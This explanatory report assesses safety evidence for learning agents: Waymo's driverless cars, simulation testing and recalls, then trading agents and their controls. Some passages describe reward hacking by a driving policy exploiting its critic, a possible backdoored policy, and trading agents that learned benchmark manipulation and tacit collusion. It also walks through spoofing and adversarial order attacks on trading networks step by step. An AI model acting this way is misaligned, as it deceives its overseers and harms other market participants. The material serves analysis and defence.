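### Tasks with no safe backup

A robot in an empty room can stop, but a jet has to keep flying, so its backup manoeuvre is a turn. A car that stops in a motorway lane may avoid the obstacle ahead but be hit by the lorry behind, and a filter that considers only the gap in front would brake anyway. Hashimoto and colleagues caution that the recovery and emergency actions many safe-learning methods take for granted may be unrealistic in many physical systems.

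Network defence has a similar problem. A filter could stop a defending agent from shutting down essential servers, but leaving an infected server running might be just as harmful. There is also no formula, like the one for stopping distance, to calculate how long an intruder will take to reach the next machine. A filter can therefore limit the agent's actions more easily than it can keep the network safe.

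Designers often make a human the backup, but people need time to take over. If a driver needs three seconds, a car at 20 m/s travels 60 metres before the driver can brake, then another 43.3 metres before it stops. The warning would have to come at least 103 metres from the obstacle. An alert at 45 metres would be too late unless the car was already braking by itself.

The X-62A stabilises itself before the pilot takes over, but its chief test pilot, Bill Gray, told The Air Current that after a safety trip, "things still look like they're going bad initially". Gray is an expert and was expecting trouble, whereas a driver who has seen the system work for months may trust it too much, as the crew of the Royal Majesty did, and be looking elsewhere. A filter that rarely needs help could make this worse, because it gives people little practice at taking over and little reason to stay alert.

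## Driverless cars and what simulation and road miles can show

A driverless taxi has no driver to take over, so the evidence for trusting it must come mostly from simulation and the miles it has driven. Waymo has published far more of this evidence than its rivals. It has nearly 4,000 cars in more than ten US cities and gives over 500,000 paid rides a week, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

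### How Waymo trains and checks its driver

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025) describes three systems that the company builds from one large neural network, the Waymo Foundation Model:

- The Driver turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with lasers) into a trajectory, the path the car plans to follow.
- The Simulator generates roads and traffic that react to what the Driver does.
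- The Critic judges how good the driving was.

Reinforcement learning takes place inside the Simulator, where the Driver receives rewards and penalties for its actions. The braking agent's designers wrote its reward as a one-line formula, whereas Waymo's training also relies on the Critic, a learned model. In a second loop, the Critic flags poor driving on real trips, Waymo generates better alternatives for the same events, and the Driver trains on those. The full-size models are too big to run in a car, so Waymo installs smaller ones trained to imitate them.

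A learned critic can be wrong, and the Driver could learn to exploit its errors, which is known as reward hacking. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) warns that without a good critic the Driver risks "grading its own homework". But the Driver, Simulator and Critic all come from the same foundation model, so they could share a blind spot. If that model interpreted rows of cones poorly, the Simulator might rarely produce realistic closures, and the Critic might not penalize the Driver for ignoring one.

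Each car also carries a validation layer, which checks every trajectory the Driver proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks those that break a limit or risk a collision. The layer is a safety filter, though not the small, easily verified kind, since Waymo says it is AI-based and itself uses techniques such as reinforcement learning. Waymo calls the layer independent, but also says in its December post that the foundation model produces both the trajectories and "signals for trajectory validation". Neither post explains how much the layer shares with the Driver, so it is unclear how exposed the two are to a common-cause failure.

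They also leave out the reward function, how much of the Driver's behaviour comes from reinforcement learning rather than from imitating recorded driving, and how often the validation layer overrides the Driver. The override rate would be especially useful, because the Driver is very reliable by itself if the layer steps in once a year per car, but most of the safety comes from the layer if it steps in every few miles.

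A Waymo car can request information from remote staff when its software is uncertain about its surroundings. The company's crash record is therefore evidence about the whole service, and cannot show how trustworthy the learned policy would be without the staff and the limits on where the cars go.

### One network or several parts

Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as Waymo competitors that prefer a single "end-to-end" network, which takes in raw sensor data and outputs steering commands. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that Waymo had tried purely end-to-end systems and that they did not meet its safety standard at the scale at which it operates.

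The disagreement is narrower than it may appear, because Waymo also trains its foundation model end to end, with error signals passing through the whole network. It has moved away from separate modules for tasks like detecting pedestrians. But its model outputs an explicit description of the scene, including objects and lanes. A validation layer can check a trajectory against that description, and engineers can use the description to calculate rewards during training. With a pure end-to-end network, they would have to get the description from another source, such as a second perception system.

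The argument for a single network is that any description designed by people may leave out something important. Waymo partly agrees, because it wants data rather than "brittle human priors" to determine what is relevant. It keeps the description but also uses richer learned signals, so the Driver is not limited to what the description contains.

Axios points out that Waymo's argument also favours the company with the longest record, and does not settle the debate. Crash rates might settle it, but Waymo's competitors have published too little about their mileage for anyone to compare them.

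### What miles without a death can prove

Suppose a car has some kind of accident at a constant rate of r per mile, and each mile is independent of the others. The chance of no accidents in n miles is

(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3 and r ≈ 3/n

After n miles without an accident, we can be 95% confident that the accident rate is below about 3/n per mile. The braking agent's limit of one collision in 3,300 encounters came from applying the same rule to 10,000 trials without a collision.

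Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied this reasoning to road deaths. Americans had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing that driverless cars have a lower rate would take

3 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years.

That is the easiest case, because it assumes a perfect record. Kalra and Paddock also asked how far cars with the same death rate per mile as human-driven cars would have to drive to measure that rate to within 20%. The random error in a count of x deaths is about 1.96 × √x at 95% confidence, so the count has to reach (1.96 ÷ 0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles. Safer cars would have to drive even farther, because they would take more miles to reach 96 deaths.

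Injuries are much easier to study because they are more common. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that driverless cars do better.

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but at least two crashes during those miles were fatal. Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and was killed by another car. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, killing one person. If those were the only two deaths, the upper limit on the death rate rises from 3/n to about 6.3/n, or 2.3 deaths per 100 million miles,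 and showing a rate below 1.09 would take about 580 million miles. Like the human figure, this calculation counts deaths regardless of who caused the crash.

The human figure is also a poor comparison because it covers the whole country and every type of road and vehicle. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to draw conclusions about deaths in the areas where it operates.

### Waymo's crash record

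Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The table shows how many crashes Waymo's cars had over 271.3 million miles, and how many human drivers would have had over the same miles. The first three rows are calculated from the company's published rates and differences.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
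|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Any injury | 1,023 | 182 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Injury, two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Injury, one vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |

These differences are too large to be due to chance. If the human figures were exactly right, the reduction in injury crashes would be between about 80% and 85%, allowing for random error in Waymo's count of 182. For serious crashes, of which Waymo had only three, the range would be about 85% to 99%.

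The human figures are harder to verify. Waymo takes them from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the same counties, leaving out freeways. Drivers fail to report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which tend to be busier and more dangerous.

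Without the first adjustment, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be about 74% lower.

Critics cited by Infobae object that the human side of the comparison includes old cars and distracted drivers. They argue that the comparison mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. A study of 25 million miles by the reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, provides some evidence against this. Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years, and 92% fewer than cars of all ages. But neither comparison shows whether Waymo drives better than a sober, attentive person. Waymo says nobody knows how many miles such people drive, so it cannot calculate a crash rate for them.

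The injury figures also make Waymo look slightly safer than it is, because its cars are often empty, while a human-driven car always has someone in it who could be hurt. The airbag figures show the same 82% reduction and should not have this problem, because airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside.

### An independent check

Waymo did this analysis itself, using methods from peer-reviewed papers by its own researchers, and it publishes the underlying data. Outside researchers working for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, have since reached a similar conclusion using a different method. Their study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), covers about 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024.

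Companies had to report even trivial contacts, such as a car scraping its underside on a driveway, to the federal government. To make the comparison fair, the three researchers read descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They decided that 22% met this test, including 64 that involved driverless Waymos. On this basis, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same urban areas.

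Waymo's cars rarely caused the crashes. They rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did and were rear-ended 40% less often, although the 40% difference could be due to chance.

The study's methods are independent of Waymo, but Waymo supplied both the crash reports and the mileage. Its San Francisco results also show how much Waymo's estimated advantage depends on the human benchmark. Waymo puts the human rate there at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. They included Oakland and other surrounding areas and did not correct for unreported crashes. Waymo's injury crash rate is 90% lower than the human rate by its own calculation and about 76% lower by theirs. Waymo has fewer crashes under both benchmarks, but the exact percentage does not deserve much confidence.

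IIHS president David Harkey said in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but that the federal reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion. Teoh and colleagues add that crashing less often than people does not by itself make a car safe. They also caution that their results may not apply to new places or other companies.

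### Old miles and new software

A crash record is evidence about the software in use when it was collected. Waymo's cars and software keep changing, so the technology on the road today may differ from what drove many of those 271 million miles. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, made this point to Fortune.

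Waymo pools the miles because splitting them by software version would leave too few for each. Suppose a new release has driven 4 million miles without a serious crash. The 3/n rule shows only that its serious-crash rate is below 0.75 per million miles, which is more than three times the human rate of 0.21. The release would need about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show that its rate is lower than the human rate.

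Pooling can also hide a bad release. Waymo's overall rate of serious crashes is about 0.011 per million miles. A release ten times worse would be expected to have 0.44 serious crashes in 4 million miles, so it would more likely than not have none.

Waymo's safety shows no sign of an overall decline in the years that Teoh and colleagues studied. Its injury crash rate fell from 0.66 per million miles in 2023 to 0.20 in 2024. Waymo says that recent miles make up most of its total because the service has grown so fast. Given this record, it is reasonable to expect the next release to do about as well as earlier ones, but only if Waymo keeps testing releases the same way.

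### Miles without attackers

Road miles provide very little evidence about deliberate attacks. The total crash rate can be written as

r + a × p

where r is the crash rate in ordinary driving, a is the number of attacks per mile, and p is the chance that an attack causes a crash. If nobody attacked the cars during the miles on record, then a was zero and the record would look the same whether p was 0 or 1.

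If someone found an attack that caused a crash half the time, and people used it once every million miles, it would add 0.5 crashes per million miles without any change in the software. That is close to Waymo's entire injury crash rate of 0.67. Because many of the cars run the same software, an attack that works on one would probably work on others.

Waymo's miles probably include some pranks and vandalism, but applying the 3/n rule to attacks requires n to be the number of attempts, not miles. If 300 attempts at one attack all fail, that attack's success rate is probably below 1%, but this bound doesn't apply to other attacks. The people who beat KataGo changed their method after each defence. A driving policy with a backdoor could also complete any number of ordinary miles without encountering its trigger.

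### Finding rare crashes in simulation

Simulation can provide more miles, and Waymo says its cars drive tens of billions of miles this way. Waymo uses closed-loop simulation, in which other road users react to the car, because in a replay of recorded traffic the other vehicles would carry on as before even if the car braked or swerved.

Most simulated miles are as uneventful as real ones. Importance sampling saves time by making dangerous events more common in the tests and then correcting for this in the calculation. If P is the probability of a test scenario in real traffic and Q is its probability in the simulator, the estimated crash rate over N tests is

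(1/N) × sum over tests of (P/Q) × C

where C is 1 if the car crashed and 0 if it did not.

Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously in one encounter out of 10,000, and the car crashes in one out of 100 of those cases and never otherwise. The true crash rate is then one in a million. Testers need about 100 crashes to estimate it with a standard error of 10%, so ordinary simulation would take 100 million encounters. If half of the simulated encounters include a dangerous cut-in, one test in 200 ends in a crash and 20,000 tests are enough, which makes the method 5,000 times faster. Testers correct for the extra cut-ins by counting each crash as 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002 of a crash, which brings the estimate back to one in a million.

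The saving depends on knowing P. If drivers really cut in once in every 1,000 encounters, the estimate will be ten times too low, and more tests will not correct it. The method also fails without warning if the simulator never produces a scenario that leads to real crashes, because Q is then zero and the scenario is left out of the estimate.

Testers often struggle to know in advance which scenarios to make more common. Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, used reinforcement learning to find them. They trained the surrounding traffic to challenge the car, and sped up the learning by using only the moments when safety was at stake. They reported that this method made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

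Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way to make the car crash. Researchers first developed it for aircraft collision avoidance. A search program controls the disturbances, such as sensor errors or a pedestrian's movements. It gets a large reward for a crash, and at every step the natural logarithm of the chosen disturbance's probability is added to its score, which penalizes unlikely disturbances. For example, a crash that needs a single one-in-1,000 event lowers the score by 6.9 points, while one that needs three one-in-100 events lowers it by 13.8, so the program selects the first. This gives engineers a plausible failure to fix, but not an estimate of how often the car will crash, because there may be many other ways to fail.

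A newer approach trains the traffic and the car against each other. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) presents a method called ADV-0, which starts from recorded traffic and repeats these steps:

1. A network that has learned how people drive proposes several paths for another vehicle.
2. The program estimates the return that the car's policy would get against each path.
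3. It picks one path at random, with probability proportional to exp(−return/τ), so paths that are bad for the car are more likely.
4. The policy trains against the chosen path.
5. The network learns to propose more paths like the damaging ones, without straying too far from normal driving.

The constant τ sets how hostile the traffic is. If three paths have estimated returns of 10, 8 and 2, the program picks the worst one about 94% of the time with τ = 2, but only half the time with τ = 10, which gives the policy more varied practice. Because the program chooses traffic paths to lower the policy's whole return, it can also expose failures other than collisions, such as the car being forced off the road.

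To save computing, ADV-0 compares each proposed path with paths the car recently took in the same scene, instead of simulating every one. This comparison cannot fully account for how the car would react to something new. In experiments, ADV-0 found a variety of failures and made policies better at handling rare situations they had not trained on. However, it is mainly a training method. Testers could infer little about the crash rate on real roads from a high crash rate against ADV-0's traffic unless they also corrected for how unusual that traffic was, as importance sampling does.

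### What a simulator leaves out

Waymo generates its simulated scenes with the Waymo World Model. It built the model on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that was trained on a very large collection of videos and generates interactive 3D environments. The Waymo World Model can produce camera and lidar data for events that Waymo's fleet has never observed, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road.

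This makes it less likely that the tests leave out an important hazard. But nobody knows the real probability of most of these scenes, so it would be hard to turn the results into a crash rate.

Suppose one real mile in 10 million contains a situation that the simulator leaves out or gets badly wrong, and the car crashes in a tenth of those situations. They would cause one crash per 100 million real miles, and the cars could drive a trillion simulated miles without revealing the problem.

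Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The test is useful because the crashes really happened, but they all involved human drivers, so it cannot reveal mistakes that only an automated car would make.

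### Closed lanes, floods and school buses

In 2026 Waymo's cars made several mistakes of that kind. The company began offering freeway rides in California in November 2025, after years of testing. By June 2026 its cars had driven onto closed freeways at least 13 times in Phoenix and the San Francisco area, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026). Waymo stopped freeway rides in May, recalled its cars in June to change the software, and gradually resumed the rides from late July.

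On November 5 three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. On November 11 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides nationwide but still tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

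| Recall | Cars | Problem | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | About 3,000 | Passed stopped school buses | Most of the violations under federal investigation came after the fix |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed for a flooded road but did not stop | Waymo restricted driving in bad weather |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones | More cars did so in the autumn |
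| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | No permanent fix when Waymo announced the recall |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Lost track of a police officer's signal | Waymo finished updating the software on November 6 |

The details come from several news reports, including *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (CBS News), *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (Fox Business, 2026) and *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (The Straits Times).

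None of this contradicts Waymo's 82% figure, which excludes freeways and counts only crashes that hurt someone. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* reports 11 entries into closed lanes between October 1 and November 9, with no collisions or injuries. These would not appear in a table of injury crashes even if it covered freeways. But 11 entries are too few for the lack of collisions to be reassuring. If each entry had a 24% chance of ending in a collision, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 11. According to Infobae, Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that dashboards of aggregate safety figures can work as publicity that plays down unusual cases and minor incidents.

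The cause of the freeway failures is only partly public. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) quotes the June recall filing as giving two possible reasons. Either the car failed to recognise the construction zone, or it was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". If the quotation is accurate, these are different problems. A detector for unfamiliar situations might help with the first, but it would do little for a car that recognises the closure and drives in anyway because it gives more weight to avoiding other hazards.

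The police-signal failure was a memory problem. In May, a car correctly stopped for an officer directing traffic at an intersection. Crossing vehicles then blocked its view of the officer. After they passed, the car drove off without permission and hit another vehicle.

None of these reports identifies reinforcement learning as the cause. A car could give closures too little weight because of a badly chosen reward, but also because it learned from human drivers or because an engineer wrote a poor rule. Waymo has not explained why its validation layer allowed the cars through. The layer may not have recognised the closures either, in which case the trajectories would have passed as legal.

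The failures do show that a company can have an excellent crash record and still be unprepared for situations that most human drivers handle easily. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, said in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) that automated cars can identify everything on the road but often can't understand context. They also show that a fix may not work. The DMV said the November incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action for the ones in May. Tiền Phong reports that three of the 11 closed-lane entries happened on November 9, three days after Waymo had tightened the limits on where its cars could go. (The DMV dates its own three-car incident to November 5, so it is unclear whether these were the same three cars.)

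California will lift the ban when Waymo demonstrates that it has fixed the problem. A count of freeway miles would be weak evidence of a fix because most of those miles contain no closure, so it would be better to count closures. By the 3/n rule, the cars would have to pass about 300 closures correctly, without help from the specialist behind the wheel, to show that they enter fewer than 1% of them. The closures would also have to vary as much as real ones do, and Waymo would have to restart the count after any major change to the software.

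## Trading agents and the controls on them

Trading firms publish much less about how their agents perform than Waymo does about its cars. A trading agent can lose its owner's money, and can harm other traders even when it makes a profit.

### Splitting a large order

Order execution is the best-documented use of reinforcement learning in finance. Suppose a pension fund asks a broker to buy 100,000 shares by the end of the day. The exchange's order book lists the offers to buy and sell at each price. Buying all the shares at once would use up the cheapest offers and force the broker to pay more for the rest, so the broker splits the purchase into many small orders.

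RBC Borealis, the AI research arm of Royal Bank of Canada (RBC), describes how its execution agent, Aiden, does this:

- The state contains several hundred measurements, such as recent price changes, the balance between buy and sell orders, and the number of shares left to buy.
- The action is a level of aggressiveness, from buying immediately to withdrawing existing orders. Another program turns this into actual orders.
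- The reward depends on the difference between the price Aiden pays and the volume-weighted average price (VWAP) of all trades in the period.

For example, if the market trades 1,000 shares at $10.00 and 3,000 at $10.04, the VWAP is $10.03. An agent that pays $10.02 on average saves a cent per share. This reward has a weakness if the VWAP includes the agent's own trades. An agent that made every trade in the period would match the VWAP exactly, however far it had pushed up the price.

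RBC trains Aiden in a simulator built from historical trading data.

Researchers also apply reinforcement learning to market making and portfolio choice. A market maker continuously offers to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one, and earns the difference, called the spread. Its main risk is holding a large inventory when the price moves against it. In portfolio choice, the agent decides how to divide money among assets, and its reward is usually the investment return, sometimes minus a penalty for risk.

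### What banks have put into use

RBC launched Aiden in autumn 2020, according to WatersTechnology's *Inside RBC's Aiden project*. RBC Borealis' *About Aiden* says a second version, Aiden Arrival, followed in 2022. RBC's article in The Trade says the VWAP version is available to clients in the UK and Europe.

FIA's *Exploring data with AI* (2018) reports that JPMorgan began using an agent called LOXM in Europe in early 2017 and worldwide by the end of that year. Informa Connect's *The latest in LOXM* (2018) describes a talk by JPMorgan's Vaslav Glukhov, who said the agent chose how many shares to order, at what price and for how long. It learned from simulated orders. Glukhov also said the bank had to be able to explain the agent's behaviour to clients and regulators.

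That requirement can be hard to meet. *JP Morgan pulls plug on deep learning model for FX algos* reports that the bank phased out a neural network it had launched in 2019 for currency trades, because of its complexity and problems interpreting data. The bank switched to simpler models that were easier to explain.

These accounts come mainly from the banks, and RBC's technical description of Aiden includes no trading results. For market making and portfolio choice, most of the public evidence comes from simulations. Firms may be using learned agents for these tasks without disclosing it, since FIA found that few banks would discuss the details of their trading systems.

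### Spoofing an agent

Anyone with access to a market can place orders, and those orders are part of what a trading agent observes. Spoofing exploits this with orders that the trader intends to cancel. Suppose the order book starts like this:

| Price | Shares for sale | Shares wanted |
|---|---|---|
| $10.02 | 300 | |
| $10.01 | 200 | |
| $9.99 | | 200 |
| $9.98 | | 300 |

An execution agent still has to buy 100 shares. It has learned to wait when the order book is balanced and to buy at once when buy orders far outnumber sell orders, because the price usually rises soon after such an imbalance. A spoofer has 100 shares to sell.

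1. The spoofer offers the 100 shares at $10.00. This order is genuine.
2. The spoofer places an order to buy 2,000 shares at $9.98, with no intention of buying them. The book now shows 2,500 shares wanted and 600 for sale.
3. The agent expects the price to rise and buys the cheapest shares available, which are the spoofer's.
4. The spoofer cancels the large order.

The spoofer could have sold immediately for $9.99, so the trick gained one cent a share, or $1 in total. The risk was that somebody would sell 2,500 shares before step 4, which would have forced the spoofer to buy 2,000 at $9.98. If the price had then fallen to $9.90, the spoofer would have lost $160 on those shares. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025) analyses this trade-off between the expected gain and the cost of an unwanted trade.

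Checking the data feed would not protect the agent, because the 2,000-share order really was in the book. The agent could ignore the balance of orders, but it would lose useful information. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analysed one day of Nasdaq data from 2012 and found that this balance helped to predict how Intel's and Microsoft's share prices would move over the next second.

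### Attacks on learned traders

Two studies from 2020 attacked neural networks that predict prices. These networks can guide automated trading, but they are not reinforcement learning agents. Neither study measured how much money a victim would lose.

*Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2020) simulates an attacker who places orders on Nasdaq. The targeted models used a minute of order-book data to predict whether a measure of the price would rise, fall or stay about the same over the next ten seconds. For Ford shares, the attack cut one network's accuracy from 36.6% to 7.2%. The attacker needed an average of about $24,000 to back the orders, but the average cost was below $1 because few of the orders led to trades. Random orders worth more than $2 million lowered accuracy by only 3.4 percentage points.

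This attacker knew the network's weights and could see the whole minute of data in advance, which is impossible in practice. A more realistic attacker prepared one sequence of orders beforehand and used it against networks it had not seen. Its orders amounted to about 1% of the book and changed 12% to 40% of correct predictions to the attacker's choice. Some of the sequences resembled spoofing, although nobody had programmed that in. The attacks hardly worked on Nvidia, whose shares were expensive and traded less often. The tests used historical data, so other traders could not react to the attacker's orders.

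In *Taking Over the Stock Market*, Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues (2020) instead gave the attacker control of the victim's price feed. The three networks they attacked predicted whether shares in large American companies would rise or fall over the next five minutes, and were right about two-thirds of the time. Changes of about 0.02% of the share price, or 4 cents on a $141 share, made the networks predict a rise more than 92% of the time. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

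Retraining on altered data helped, but when 40% of the retraining examples were altered, the attack still worked about 70% of the time, and accuracy on normal data fell from almost 70% to just under 60%. Comparing feeds from several brokers could expose a false price, but it costs more, and the feeds can differ even when nobody has tampered with them.

More recent work also considers learned agents as the manipulators. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes an agent that learned to manipulate a financial benchmark when its only goal was profit, an example of reward hacking. However, manipulation may be harder to learn in a real market. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) notes that errors in estimating how trades move prices can severely reduce the opportunities for manipulation.

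### Training a market maker against an adversary

In *Robust Market Making via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Spooner and Savani (2020) trained a market maker against a second agent that controlled market conditions. At each of 200 steps, the adversary chose the price trend, how often other traders placed orders, and how sensitive those traders were to the market maker's prices. The market maker observed only the time and its inventory, then set its buying and selling prices. Its reward was the change in the value of its cash and shares, and the adversary received the negative of that reward.

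The table shows results in a simulated market with no adversary. The Sharpe ratio here is average final wealth divided by its standard deviation, so a higher number means steadier profits.

| Training | Average wealth | Standard deviation | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed conditions | 67.0 | 12.0 | 5.57 |
| Random conditions | 66.7 | 11.8 | 5.65 |
| Adversary | 65.1 | 6.7 | 9.78 |
| Random conditions, small inventory penalty | 65.9 | 7.2 | 9.11 |

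Adversarial training reduced the market maker's average wealth by about 3% and the standard deviation of its wealth by 44%. The adversary could move the price against any shares the market maker held, so the market maker learned to keep its inventory small. Training against adversaries that controlled only the frequency of orders, or only traders' sensitivity to price, brought no benefit. A simple penalty for holding inventory achieved most of the improvement, at least in this test.

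Yang and Xu (2026), in *Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact*, tested a version of the method in a more realistic simulator, where orders arrive in bursts and trades move the price. They compared training methods by the average of the worst 10% of outcomes. Adversarial training beat training under random conditions in only 9 of 19 simulated test markets. A new version with memory beat training under random conditions in 18 of them and the earlier method in all 19. The memory may not account for all of the improvement, because the new version's adversary also controlled the bursts and price effects during training.

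### Losses without an attacker

Traders usually test a strategy on past prices in a backtest. A firm that tries many strategies and keeps the best one tends to select a lucky one, just as an agent that compares many simulated plans tends to pick an overrated one. If a firm tests 100 unrelated strategies with no predictive value on a year of data, the best will typically have a Sharpe ratio of around 2.5, which would be excellent if it were real. That strategy's expected profit in the following year is zero, before trading costs.

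Marcos López de Prado, a specialist in quantitative investing, told FIA that most researchers fit their models too closely to a historical scenario that will not happen again. Holding back some data for a final test helps, but only if the firm doesn't keep testing models on it until one passes.

A backtest, like a replay of recorded traffic, doesn't react to the agent. A strategy that profits on 100 shares might lose money on 100,000 because its own buying would raise the price.

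Even a properly tested agent can fail if the market changes. Spooner and Savani took agents trained under fixed market conditions and tested them under randomly chosen conditions. The agents' average wealth stayed the same, but its variance almost doubled. Real markets can change more than this, partly because traders adapt. The fund manager Ernest Chan told FIA, "If you beat someone, that person won't trade the same next time."

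### Agents that learn to collude

Learning agents can also harm a market by competing too little. Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated learning agents that traded on private information about an asset's value. According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), the agents learned to react less strongly to their information than competing traders would. This raised their profits above the competitive level, but made prices less informative and trading harder for others. The agents learned to do this in two ways, without communicating or agreeing to it.

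One was the threat of punishment. Suppose two traders each earn 6 a day if both trade cautiously and 4 if both trade aggressively. If only one is aggressive, that trader earns 9 today, but the other responds by trading aggressively from then on, so both earn 4 a day. With a daily discount factor of γ, staying cautious is worth more if

6/(1 − γ) > 9 + 4γ/(1 − γ)

which is true when γ is above 0.6. In the simulations, this kind of collusion appeared only when prices were not too efficient and the traders' information advantage was not too large.

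The other was a shared learning error, which the survey calls "artificial stupidity". Suppose aggressive trading earns 5 on average, with a standard deviation of 10, while cautious trading reliably earns 3. An agent that tries aggressive trading once has a 42% chance of earning less than 3. It may then stop trading aggressively and never learn that doing so earns more on average. If all the agents make this error, they trade cautiously without threatening one another. This collusion persisted even in efficient markets.

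Market makers may do something similar. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) describes a study by Cont and Xiong in which competing agents settled on spreads above the competitive level, which raises trading costs for everyone else.

It is unclear how often such collusion would happen outside a simulator. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, notes that some earlier results did not survive the addition of noise, and that agents that explore more may collude less. Frick's *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) simulated two identical sellers using a newer learning algorithm and found that they could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods. In 36% of simulations, punishment made it unprofitable for either seller to change its price for one period. 50,000 periods take about 14 hours if each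 lasts a second, but 137 years if each lasts a day. Fast markets therefore give agents more opportunity to learn to collude, although they are also noisier than Frick's simulation.

### Knight Capital and the purpose of trading controls

The brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $460 million on August 1, 2012 because of faulty software that involved no learning agent. The American securities regulator, the SEC (2013), found that Knight had installed new code incorrectly, which activated a defective old function in its order router. The function could not detect when it had filled an order, so it kept sending orders. In 45 minutes, the router sent over 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and Knight traded 397 million shares.

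A cap of 100 orders for each customer order would have limited Knight's router to 21,200 orders, about 0.5% of what it sent. The SEC found that Knight had no adequate control to compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Knight's limits also could not stop orders that took the whole firm over its capital thresholds. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them.

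These checks would work equally well on a learned agent because they do not depend on why it placed an order. Firms generally combine several:

| Control | What it does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade checks | Reject orders that are too large or too far from the market price | Many acceptable orders that add up to a large position |
| Position and loss limits | Block further trading when total holdings or losses are too high | A sudden price change that affects existing holdings |
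| Kill switch | Cancels waiting orders and blocks new ones | Shares the firm already owns or owes |
| Model validation | Tests the agent before use and after changes | Conditions that the tests left out |
| Market surveillance | Searches trading records for signs of manipulation | Patterns that its rules do not describe |

A kill switch is a limited backup because it blocks new orders but leaves existing positions open. When Knight stopped sending orders, it held unwanted shares worth about $3.5 billion and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own, according to Courthouse News. A 3% move against all of these positions would have cost Knight about $200 million. Position limits have to act early enough to keep the remaining positions manageable.

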